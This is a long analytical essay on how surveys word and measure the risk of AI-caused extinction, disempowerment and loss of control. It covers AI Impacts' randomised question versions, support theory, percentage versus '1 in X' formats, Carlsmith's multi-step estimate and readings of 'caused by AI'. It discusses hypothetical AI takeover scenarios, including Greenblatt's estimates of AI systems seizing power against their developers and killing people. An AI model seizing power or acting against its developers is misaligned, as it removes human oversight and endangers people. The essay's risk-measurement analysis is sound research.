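Humanity could also lose control without any AI system trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. Workers spend their wages, so companies make what workers want. States depend on taxes from their citizens' labour, so they have a reason to listen to their citizens. If AI does the work more cheaply, each company and each state has an incentive to replace people, and those that refuse fall behind. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little need to please its voters. People might try to use the state to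 protect their economic position, but companies that have grown rich from AI could spend money to influence the state.

The milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe is relative disempowerment. People stay rich, perhaps through a universal basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, the more extreme outcome, people can't get basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, which could plausibly end in extinction. A forecaster who expects this should give a low probability to an "AI takeover", if the term means a seizure of power, and a high one to "disempowerment".

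*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies to Kulveit and colleagues that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad. It argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI systems that share human goals might increase people's effective control over events. This is a strong objection to counting every delegated decision as a loss, but it is less convincing when applied to absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer feed themselves.

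"Loss of control" is vaguer still. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's definition, in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The playbook points out that, read literally, this definition covers extinction, since nobody would be left to regain control. The definition could also cover a single program that spreads across the internet and does little harm.

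*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes researchers for discussing loss of control at length without first defining control. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees, and one group can have it while another doesn't. The paper concludes that AI far below superintelligence can already reduce it. If a survey used this definition without specifying how much control people must lose, and for how long, the correct probability of losing control would be close to 100%.

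In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales also asks what it would mean for AI to disempower people. As Chin and colleagues summarize his answer, AI systems might exercise power over people, undermine their ability to get what they want, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. An AI system could play that key role while treating everyone well, so a forecaster who counts only domination will give a lower probability than one who counts all three.

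### How the outcomes overlap

Some writers treat extinction as a kind of disempowerment. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 and gives extinction as an example. This makes sense because extinction would end human influence, but in everyday usage, disempowerment suggests that people survive without power. The table compares extinction, loss of control to AI (in Dung's broad sense, which includes extinction) and loss of humanity's long-term potential.

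| What happens | Extinction? | Loss of control to AI? | Loss of long-term potential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over and kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems take over and people live on | No | Yes | 95% likely, for Carlsmith |
| A war fought with AI kills most people, and the survivors rebuild | No | No | No |
| The same war, but the survivors can never rebuild | No | No | Yes |
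| A dictator uses AI to rule the world permanently | No | No, a human is in charge | Yes |
| People knowingly hand power to AI systems that share their goals | No | Disputed | Disputed |

Surveys often ask for the probability of extinction or disempowerment. To avoid counting anything twice, one can split this into two parts that can't both happen:

P(extinction or disempowerment) = P(extinction) + P(disempowerment without extinction)

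An answer of 25% could mean 24% for extinction and 1% for survival without control, or the reverse. The first respondent thinks a catastrophe would almost certainly kill everyone, while the second thinks people would almost certainly survive it but lose control to machines. If the survey publishes only the total, readers can't tell these beliefs apart and can conclude only that the respondent's estimate for extinction is at most 25%.

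### Separate estimates from one person

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published separate estimates in 2023 after people misinterpreted numbers he had given on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans" to mean more than half.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
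| of which, because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| of which, for other reasons, such as more destructive wars | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% consists of 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths without a takeover, and 15% for other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia or a society that drives itself mad. Outcomes in which most people die account for only 20 of the 46 percentage points. Without changing his views, he could truthfully give his probability of doom as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the question.

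Christiano warned that his numbers had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. The gap between 11% and 46% would remain even if his beliefs never changed, so this variation doesn't explain it.

Christiano's list also narrowed his disagreement with one reader, who put the probability of an irreversibly worse future at 80% to 90% and had assumed that Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. Another reader put the probability of takeover at 24%, doom at 31% and the death of everyone at 15% to 20%. The last figure was lower than the one for takeover because many people went on to live reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers he pictured. He also assigned 33% to futures that wouldn't fit any of his categories.

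People who give similar estimates of extinction can disagree widely about the probability of doom. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reportedly put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. The commenter who reported this gave 10% for extinction by 2050 but 60% for doom, in which the commenter also included later extinctions and bad futures that people survive. The two would nearly agree in a survey about extinction by 2050, although the commenter's estimate of doom is about five times Buterin's.

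### From takeover to deaths to extinction

In the 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, assumes that AI systems working against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. Given such a takeover, he expects about half of the people alive to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25%.

Greenblatt argues that AI systems that expanded their factories without limit might boil the oceans, which would kill everyone as a side effect. But sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of the resources these systems could eventually command, so even a slight wish to keep humans alive might be enough. He thinks such a wish is about 85% likely and would fail to protect people about 20% of the time, for example because rival AI systems were racing one another. After some adjustments, he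 gets a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for AI systems that actively want to kill people and about 5% for killing during the takeover itself, and rounds the total to 25%.

In the other 75% of cases, he expects an average of 35% of people to die. The average toll over all takeovers is therefore

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

or roughly half of humanity. This is an average, and it doesn't mean that a takeover has a 50% chance of killing most people.

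The estimate depends heavily on how likely the AI systems are to care about humans at all. Greenblatt puts the chance of even slight concern at 85%, but one reader thought 10% to 15% was more plausible. Using the lower figure in Greenblatt's model would by itself make extinction the usual result of a takeover.

His definitions are also unusual. He counts people as dead if an AI system rewires their brains without their consent so thoroughly that they become someone else, but not if they agree to continue as digital copies. Extinction means that every human is dead by these rules within 300 years of the takeover, and because of it.

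The beliefs of one AI safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, can be followed through all three outcomes. In 2026 he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly accepted Greenblatt's estimates of what would follow.

| Outcome | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover within ten years | Stated directly | 35% |
| Average share of humanity killed as a result | 0.35 × 0.50 | 17.5% |
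| Extinction as a result | 0.35 × 0.25 | About 9% |
| Takeover without extinction | 0.35 × 0.75 | About 26% |

A headline about takeover would report a risk four times as high as one about extinction, although both would describe the same opinion. Applying the same ten-year deadline to extinction could widen the gap, because under Greenblatt's definition the last human might die centuries after the takeover. The chance of extinction within those ten years would therefore be lower than 9%, perhaps much lower.

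### Surveys that combine the outcomes

Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, its organizers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They collected answers in February from leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, 59 of whom allowed publication. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

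The question didn't define disempowerment, and the comments show that respondents weren't all estimating the same event. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third excluded the deliberate creation of a successor species that kept many human values. A fourth wondered how much control most people have even today over how they spend their time.

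The question also didn't specify whether a human dictator who used AI to rule forever would count, even though in the same survey 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to go into preventing such takeovers. It didn't mention AI as the cause either, so a respondent could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The attendees had already chosen to work on these dangers, and one critic thought the invitations favoured a circle that represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk.

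In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization known for its pessimism about AI, asked roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". He avoided the word "disempowerment". In one version of the question, the cause was too little technical research on AI safety, and in the other it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied. Their median estimates were 20% for the first version and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

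A critic objected that comparing the future with what it could have been encourages high estimates, because the future will almost certainly fall short of the best possible one. People rarely arrange anything perfectly, the critic argued, and small differences in how they set up an advanced civilization could have huge effects. Bensinger replied that he had asked about a drastic loss for this reason. He wouldn't count the loss of one galaxy that humanity might have settled, but he would count the loss of a tenth of all reachable galaxies. Greaves suggests a much higher threshold of 50% or 90%, so a future that kept 80% of its possible value would be a catastrophe by Bensinger's definition but not by hers. Bensinger agreed with another critic that stating a percentage would have improved the question.

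Some respondents' estimates depended heavily on how they read the question. One answered 50% to the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, counting futures in which nobody ever builds AI good enough to achieve the best outcomes. Under a narrower reading, the answer would have been about 15%. Another respondent answered 56% but would have answered 38% if he had taken the words literally, because the people deploying AI might themselves have bad intentions. A third couldn't tell whether "drastically less" meant a terrible future or a wonderful one that could have been better still, and gave an estimate between the two.

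Another survey of AI risk researchers around the same time used Bostrom's definition and found a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 23%, even though it also counted deliberate misuse of AI. The definition may have lowered the estimates, but the samples also differed. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. Its respondents also chose from a list of percentages, fourteen of which were below 10%.

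### How the press shortens the question

In 2023, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* omitted disempowerment. Its opening sentence gave 5% as the chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", which also adds loss of control to the outcome.

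Extinction is only one part of the combined outcome, so the headline's 5% is an upper limit on the researchers' estimate for extinction, not the estimate itself. It is not known how much lower they would have put extinction alone. If someone's entire 5% came from AI takeovers, and they believed, as Greenblatt does, that a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction, their figure for extinction would be 1.25%. It would be the full 5% if they thought every takeover would kill everyone.

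The shorter wording can also lead readers to reject the 5% because somebody would surely survive, although the researchers didn't claim otherwise. Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted that AI could reach the last survivors. That doubt is a good reason to lower an estimate of extinction but almost no reason to lower an estimate of disempowerment, because an AI system could control the world's economy and armies without finding those people.

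### Which outcome to ask about

Extinction has the advantage that people with different values can agree on whether it has happened. Apart from disputes about digital copies and tiny surviving populations, identifying it requires no judgement about what makes a future worthwhile. Ord and fellow researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might help in scientific settings, where evaluative language is often unwelcome. She wasn't convinced that this was a reason to prefer such a definition, and she regards extinction as too narrow to cover all existential catastrophes.

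Permanent disempowerment is much harder to verify. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, a society's failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that it never will. In Greaves's example of a secretly permanent dictatorship, citizens could spend their whole lives reasonably expecting freedom. Gradual disempowerment may not have a start date either. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of laws, but they list the point at which human influence becomes critically weak as an open research question.

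But a question about extinction alone would leave out much of what people fear, including most of Christiano's 46%. Greenblatt adds that, under most people's worldviews, whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction shouldn't much affect what they do, because humanity would lose most of its future either way. Someone who raised that chance from 10% to 90% would multiply their estimate of extinction from takeover by nine without changing their estimate of takeover. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might reasonably object that the difference matters a great deal.

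The practical approach is to ask about extinction and loss of human control as separate outcomes that don't overlap. Researchers could ask for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and for the probability that AI systems hold effective power over the world's governments in 2100 while people are still alive. They would also need to specify whether rule by a person who depends on AI counts as loss of control. Replacing "permanent" with a fixed period, such as 20 years in which people have no way to reverse the loss, would make loss of control easier to check, but would also include some cases from which humanity later recovers.

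## Experiments with question wording and answer format

The AI researchers' median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment comes from a survey that randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question. Because the groups differ only by chance, any difference in their answers that is too large to be explained by chance must come from the wording. Comparing separate surveys, such as those of the AI researchers and the Harvard audience, can't isolate the effect of wording, because the respondents differ as well as the questions.

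The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to every author it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. It offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work, and 2,778 people took part, 15% of those it reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also gives the means and the spread of the answers.

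### One outcome, three wordings

Each respondent typed a probability in answer to one of three versions of the question. All three included the phrase "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause and the time frame.

| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question: "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
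| Control question: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year question: "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

As in 2022, the control question has a higher median than the general question, although it describes a narrower event. The two means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and given the spread of answers, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 means were similar, at 15.7% and 20.5%, with about 150 people in each group.

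The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, though, because people who type a probability usually choose a round number. On the general question, the median was 5% and 47% of people answered 10% or more, so at most about 3% can have typed anything between 5% and 10%. With so few answers in between, the median is 5% when slightly fewer than half of a group answer 10% or more, and 10% when slightly more than half do. An increase of about four percentage points in the share answering 10% or more was enough to double it. On the 100-year question, that share was six points lower than on the general question, and the median was still 5%.

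Bunching at round numbers can't explain why the mean rose too. The control question may have raised answers because "human inability to control" tells people how AI could cause extinction, while "future AI advances" leaves them to work that out. Another possibility is that some people misread the control question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans couldn't control AI, a probability that could reasonably be much higher. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The middle half of the answers spanned 29 points on the control question and 19 on the general one, which suggests that mentioning control raised high answers more than low ones.

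Adding the 100-year deadline lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%. Taken at face value, these means imply that the researchers believed almost nine-tenths of the risk falls within the next century. However, they may have paid little attention to the deadline, since each of them saw only one version of the question.

People's estimates vary greatly with the deadline when they can compare several deadlines. In a survey reported in *public opinion about existential risk*, members of the public gave a median chance of 1% that humans would die out from any cause in the next 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years. The survey found no significant difference between asking whether humans would "go extinct" and whether they would "be wiped out". More violent language doesn't seem to raise estimates if it gives people no new reason to expect the event.

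### Why naming the possibilities changes the answer

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation for results of this kind, which they called support theory. On their account, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence and examples that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is A's share of the total:

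P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each description. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities tends to increase its support, because the list reminds people of things they had overlooked. For example, people give a higher total to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes of death than they give to "natural causes", although the list covers the same deaths.

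Suppose extinction has a support of 1 and survival a support of 9, so the judged probability of extinction is 1/10, or 10%. Changing only the wording of the question can change this estimate. If the question lists an engineered virus, hijacked weapons and runaway factories, and this doubles the support for extinction, the estimate rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If it instead lists several ways things could go well, and this raises the support for survival to 15, the estimate falls to 1/16, or about 6%.

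The control question produced a more extreme result, because a single route to disaster received a higher probability than all routes together. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same pattern in 1983. People thought a flood that was caused by a California earthquake and drowned more than a thousand people was more likely than a flood that deadly anywhere in North America.

Another question in the survey of AI researchers had the opposite effect. Grace and colleagues told all respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would one day exist. The respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Only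 38% of respondents gave it 10% or more.

These answers should, if anything, have been higher than those to the general question, because the five-outcome question assumes that extremely capable AI exists and "extremely bad" can include disasters short of extinction or disempowerment. Yet their mean was little more than half of the general question's 16.2%. One explanation, from support theory, is that the other four options remind people of other ways the future could turn out. Having to make the five probabilities add up to 100% may also lower the answers, since anyone who enters 40% for a disaster must take those points from the other four outcomes, which they don't have to do when there is only one box.

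The format mainly affected the answers of the worried minority, which the median does not reflect. The median was 5% for both questions, and on this basis Grace and colleagues describe the answers as "mostly consistent", which is fair for the typical respondent.

The median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. A separate survey of machine learning researchers in 2019 offered the same five outcomes and found a median of 2%. Answers to similar questions therefore varied between surveys about as much as they varied between some wordings.

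Other surveys don't ask for a probability. In 2022, 36% of 327 language-processing researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This share of respondents can't be compared with a median probability, because someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both agree that such a catastrophe is plausible.

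### How far wording moves the same people's forecasts of AI progress

The survey's questions about timing show how much AI researchers' answers about their own field can depend on wording. Grace and colleagues used two formats to ask when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible. They gave 837 people a set of dates and asked how likely it was to be feasible by each one. They gave 875 others three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. A person with consistent beliefs would give matching answers in both formats, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years and the second group's implied the same chance after 17.

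Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a larger difference. Some researchers forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The table shows the years by which the researchers gave each milestone a 50% chance.

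| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the forecast for all tasks moved 13 years closer. Changing the question's wording moved the 2023 forecast more than five times as far.

This gap may not be entirely a framing effect. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and people also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may make full automation seem further away. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that some people may also have pictured robots doing physical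 work, or have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility.

By comparison, the researchers' answers about extinction were fairly stable. Their means ranged from 9% to 19.4%, roughly a factor of two, while asking about occupations instead of tasks lengthened the predicted wait from 24 years to 93. But the survey varied only the description of extinction and always asked for a percentage, so it didn't test how the answers would change if people had to express a very small probability in another form.

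### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute made that change in the public survey that accompanied its 2022 tournament, and the typical estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million. According to the institute's report on the tournament, the survey's participants were 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, compared with 6% among the tournament's experts and 1% among its superforecasters.

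In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The institute then asked them to complete the phrase "1-in-X" for each risk. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%.

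The follow-up made two changes at once, so it can't show which one mattered. The list of examples may have lowered the answers by making tiny probabilities seem normal. The "1 in X" format may have had the same effect without any list, because people mostly see such odds for lotteries and rare accidents, but see percentages for elections and the weather. Researchers could separate these effects by giving random groups the list with percentages, the "1 in X" format without a list, or a list of fairly common events such as rolling a six. The institute also asked its questions in a fixed order, so some people may have taken the second request as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

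The estimates fell sharply, but the ratio between them hardly changed. The median for extinction from AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in the "1 in X" format. This suggests that people have a reasonably stable idea of how much of the danger comes from AI, even if they have almost no idea how large the total is. Surveys of the public may therefore be more useful for comparing risks than for estimating their size.

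Neither format clearly shows what respondents believe. The percentage answer may be too high because people who think extinction is "very unlikely" tend to pick a small whole number, and 5% sounds small. But the median answer of 1 in 15 million is hard to accept as a considered belief, because it implies that human extinction by 2100 is less likely than a particular newborn becoming president. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years. If humans faced only that background risk, the chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100 would be about 1 in 13,000, more than a thousand times higher than the median answer. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their background risk may be lower, but nuclear weapons add to their total risk.

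Asking for percentages doesn't produce stable answers either. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, found in its earlier work that US respondents gave a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. The college graduates' median answer to almost the same question was 2%. The samples differ, but a sevenfold gap between two surveys that both use percentages is another sign that many people make up their answer on the spot.

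It matters more whether AI researchers would also lower their estimates, because people quote their 5%. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey that they probably wouldn't. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to type a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would answer 5%. Many researchers also typed 10% or 50%, which would be strange ways to express tiny probabilities. And researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave somewhat higher estimates than those who hadn't, although they had presumably considered other examples of rare events while doing so.

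The college graduates' answers weaken the first of these arguments. Their median was also 5%, and it then fell to 1 in 15 million, while the argument depends on such a shift being implausible. The argument from further thought is better, but Grace and colleagues point out that people may think a lot about AI risk because they were already worried. Researchers also have more practice with numbers than the public, though not all of them handled the survey's format well. On the timing questions, 206 people gave probabilities that fell as the years went by, which is impossible.

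Grace also notes that she knows of only one study that has found such a large effect, so the size of the effect in other groups is uncertain. But even if it were a thousand times smaller among researchers, it would still reduce their 5% estimate to less than 0.01%.

The dispute resurfaced when Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cited the 750,000-fold drop as evidence that wording can have an enormous influence. Connacher Murphy, an author of the panel's report, replied that this was a problem of measuring very low probabilities and shouldn't be confused with framing in general. A format that distorts tiny probabilities may have little effect on an estimate of 30% or 60%, but it could still distort estimates of extinction risk, many of which are very low. Murphy added that the panel was running its own tests of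 framing.

Bouchard's essay and the discussion it started also showed that the format of one question had misled readers rather than respondents. Panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Their average forecast for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute initially reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario answers 30%, and so does someone who is only 51% sure. The institute corrected its report in December 2025.

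The correction matters for risk estimates because the panel also gave separate probabilities of catastrophe for slow and rapid progress. Combining those into one overall figure requires weighting each by the probability of that kind of progress. The expected share of votes is a different quantity, so it can't simply be used as the weight.

### Multiplying the steps

According to support theory, people tend to give an event a higher probability when the alternative ways it could happen are listed. Dividing an event into steps that must all happen tends to lower the estimate, because each further step multiplies the total by a number below one. The best-known example is Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He assigned each of six steps a probability of at least 40%, but their product is about 5%.

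Small changes to the probability of each step can greatly change the final estimate. Lowering each of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten percentage points reduces the estimate from 5.1% to 1.6%. Raising each by ten points, with the last one capped at 100%, increases it to about 13%. Two people could find each other's answers reasonable at every step and still reach final estimates that differ eightfold.

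The first step is also a forecast of AI progress, so it is sensitive to wording. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people could build the relevant kind of AI by 2070. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of automating all occupations by 2116, so their probability for 2070 must have been below 50%. Using that forecast for the first step and keeping Carlsmith's other five probabilities would give an overall estimate below 4%. The researchers' forecast for all tasks would put the first step above 50%. Carlsmith's definition of the technology matches neither forecast, so the comparison shows only how much the estimate could depend on the choice of definition.

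Critics reply that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps produces low numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. It arises partly because each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened, which people find hard to imagine. By Carlsmith's fifth step, for example, AI systems have already sought power and caused about a trillion dollars of damage. People in a world where that has happened are probably worse at controlling AI than people in ours, so the chance of permanent disempowerment should be higher than it seems today.

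People are also reluctant to give any uncertain step a probability close to 100%, so the combined probability falls as the number of steps rises. Carlsmith put 40% on the claim that safe systems would be much harder to build than tempting but dangerous ones. If someone split that claim into two equally likely parts, each would need a probability of about 63% to keep the combined figure at 40%. Someone who gave each part 50% would get 25% instead, and Carlsmith's final figure would drop to 3.2%, even though the argument would be the same.

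The remaining objection is that a chain describes only one route to catastrophe. Catastrophes that skip a step or happen another way need their own estimates. Carlsmith's calculation was never meant to cover all of them, so the objection applies to readers who treat his 5% as the total risk from AI.

Despite these criticisms, multiplication is the correct way to combine steps if the conditional probabilities are right. It also guards against the opposite error of believing a detailed story because each part follows naturally from the last. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a structured debate between people with high and low estimates of AI risk. The sceptics tended to doubt theoretical arguments with many steps, while the worried participants gave them more weight.

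The result also depends on which outcome one divides into steps. Suppose someone lists six things that must go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The probability of catastrophe is

0.6⁶ ≈ 5%

The same person then lists six things that must go right to avoid one. Developers must learn to control their systems, no company may cut corners, no government may steal the technology and misuse it, and so on. At 90% each, the probability of avoiding catastrophe is

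0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. All twelve answers may seem moderate, but the estimates of catastrophe differ almost tenfold. Avoiding a catastrophe and suffering one should add up to 100%, and here they add up to only 58%.

An argument about AI risk can therefore be partly about the burden of proof. People treat safety as the default when they list what must go wrong, and disaster as the default when they list what must go right. Asking one person for both lists would reveal the inconsistency and make them decide which answer to change. They might find that a supposed requirement for safety isn't necessary, because a company could cut corners without causing a disaster, or that they had missed several routes to catastrophe.

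### Do the surveys plant the idea of extinction?

Some critics think surveys such as the one by AI Impacts create the concern they measure. A researcher who has never considered human extinction might take the question as a sign that the possibility is serious, and type 5% to avoid seeming careless. Critics also suspect that researchers worried about AI are more likely to take part, and that others leave when they see the subject.

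AI Impacts has strong evidence against the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part in its survey. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Even if everyone who left early or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried, the median answer to that question would still have been 5%. Women and people who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond, but this probably didn't inflate the median, because women were only about a tenth of the researchers and those who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates than others, with a median of 10%.

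People with a special interest in the subject do not account for the result either. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. The median was still 5% among those who had thought about these effects only a little or very little.

That last finding is weaker evidence against the charge that the survey itself suggests the idea to respondents. People who have barely thought about a subject are the most likely to take a hint from the question, so critics would expect a median of 5% among them. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents rated more familiar dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. This may have made extinction less prominent, but all respondents later saw it given as the example of an "extremely bad" outcome before they reached the question about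 extinction or disempowerment.

The survey's design would allow a partial test, because the two halves of the sample should give different answers if mentioning familiar dangers first changes how people divide 100% among the five outcomes. A better test would remove the words "e.g. human extinction" for a random half of respondents, or replace them with another example. Grace concedes that it isn't clear what people have in mind when they answer. Some respondents commented on outcomes other than extinction, and she thinks literal extinction may make up only a small part of their estimates. If so, the example hasn't made everyone think of extinction, but headlines about the "risk of extinction" are even further from what the researchers meant.

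### Deaths and causes as experimental variables

None of these surveys randomised the number of deaths. The 2022 tournament asked the same people about the death of a tenth of humanity and about extinction, and a person who sees both questions will naturally give the less severe event a higher probability. An experiment would give each group a different threshold and compare their answers. If the answers hardly differed between a million deaths and 800 million, they would reflect a general level of worry about AI rather than a belief about the size of the disaster. The small effect of the 100-year deadline makes this a real possibility.

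Such an experiment would need a large sample. Answers in the survey of AI researchers varied so much that detecting a difference of three percentage points between two means would take roughly 900 people for each threshold, and few expert surveys are that large. Differences as large as those between the tournament's thresholds would be easier to detect.

The control question comes closest to an experiment on the causal clause, because it replaced "future AI advances" with a more specific cause. But both versions used the word "causing" and left respondents to decide whether AI had to be the main cause, or whether it was enough for AI to make a war or an epidemic worse.

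## What "caused by AI" can mean when there are several causes

If an AI system takes over a laboratory and kills everyone without human help, AI has clearly caused the catastrophe. In most of the disasters that forecasters describe, people also play a part. A general orders an attack or a terrorist releases a virus, and AI makes the act easier, faster or more likely. Whether AI then counts as the cause depends on what "cause" means, and lawyers, philosophers and epidemiologists have several competing definitions.

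An invented example shows how much the choice of reading can change an estimate. Suppose a forecaster considers 1,000 equally likely futures and expects a catastrophe in 100 of them. The table groups these 100 futures by the part AI plays and shows how many count as "caused by AI" under three readings of the phrase.

| What happens | Futures | AI must act alone | But-for cause | Contributing cause |
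|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems bring about the catastrophe by themselves | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| People release a pathogen they could not have made without AI | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| AI speeds up a crisis that ends in nuclear war; without AI, no war | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| AI speeds up a crisis that ends in nuclear war; without AI, war anyway | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| AI plays no part | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
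| Total | 100 | 10 | 45 | 60 |
| Risk "caused by AI" | | 1% | 4.5% | 6% |

The forecaster's beliefs about the world are the same in every column, but the highest answer is six times the lowest. That is slightly more than the factor of 5.6 between experts' and superforecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe in the 2022 tournament. Nobody has shown that those two groups read the causal clause differently, but a difference in reading could produce a gap that large by itself.

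### Would it have happened without AI?

Courts in the English-speaking world usually start with the but-for test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a court asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If it would have, the act is normally not a cause. The test suits anyone deciding whether to restrict AI, because it picks out the 45 futures in which catastrophe would not have happened without AI.

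But-for claims are hard to prove because they concern something that never happened. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone destroys the life preserver on a tug, and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. Whether he would have lived but for that act depends on whether someone would have thrown the life preserver in time, and far enough. To sort the 30 nuclear wars into two groups of 15, a historian would have to know what the leaders would have done with a week to think instead of an hour.

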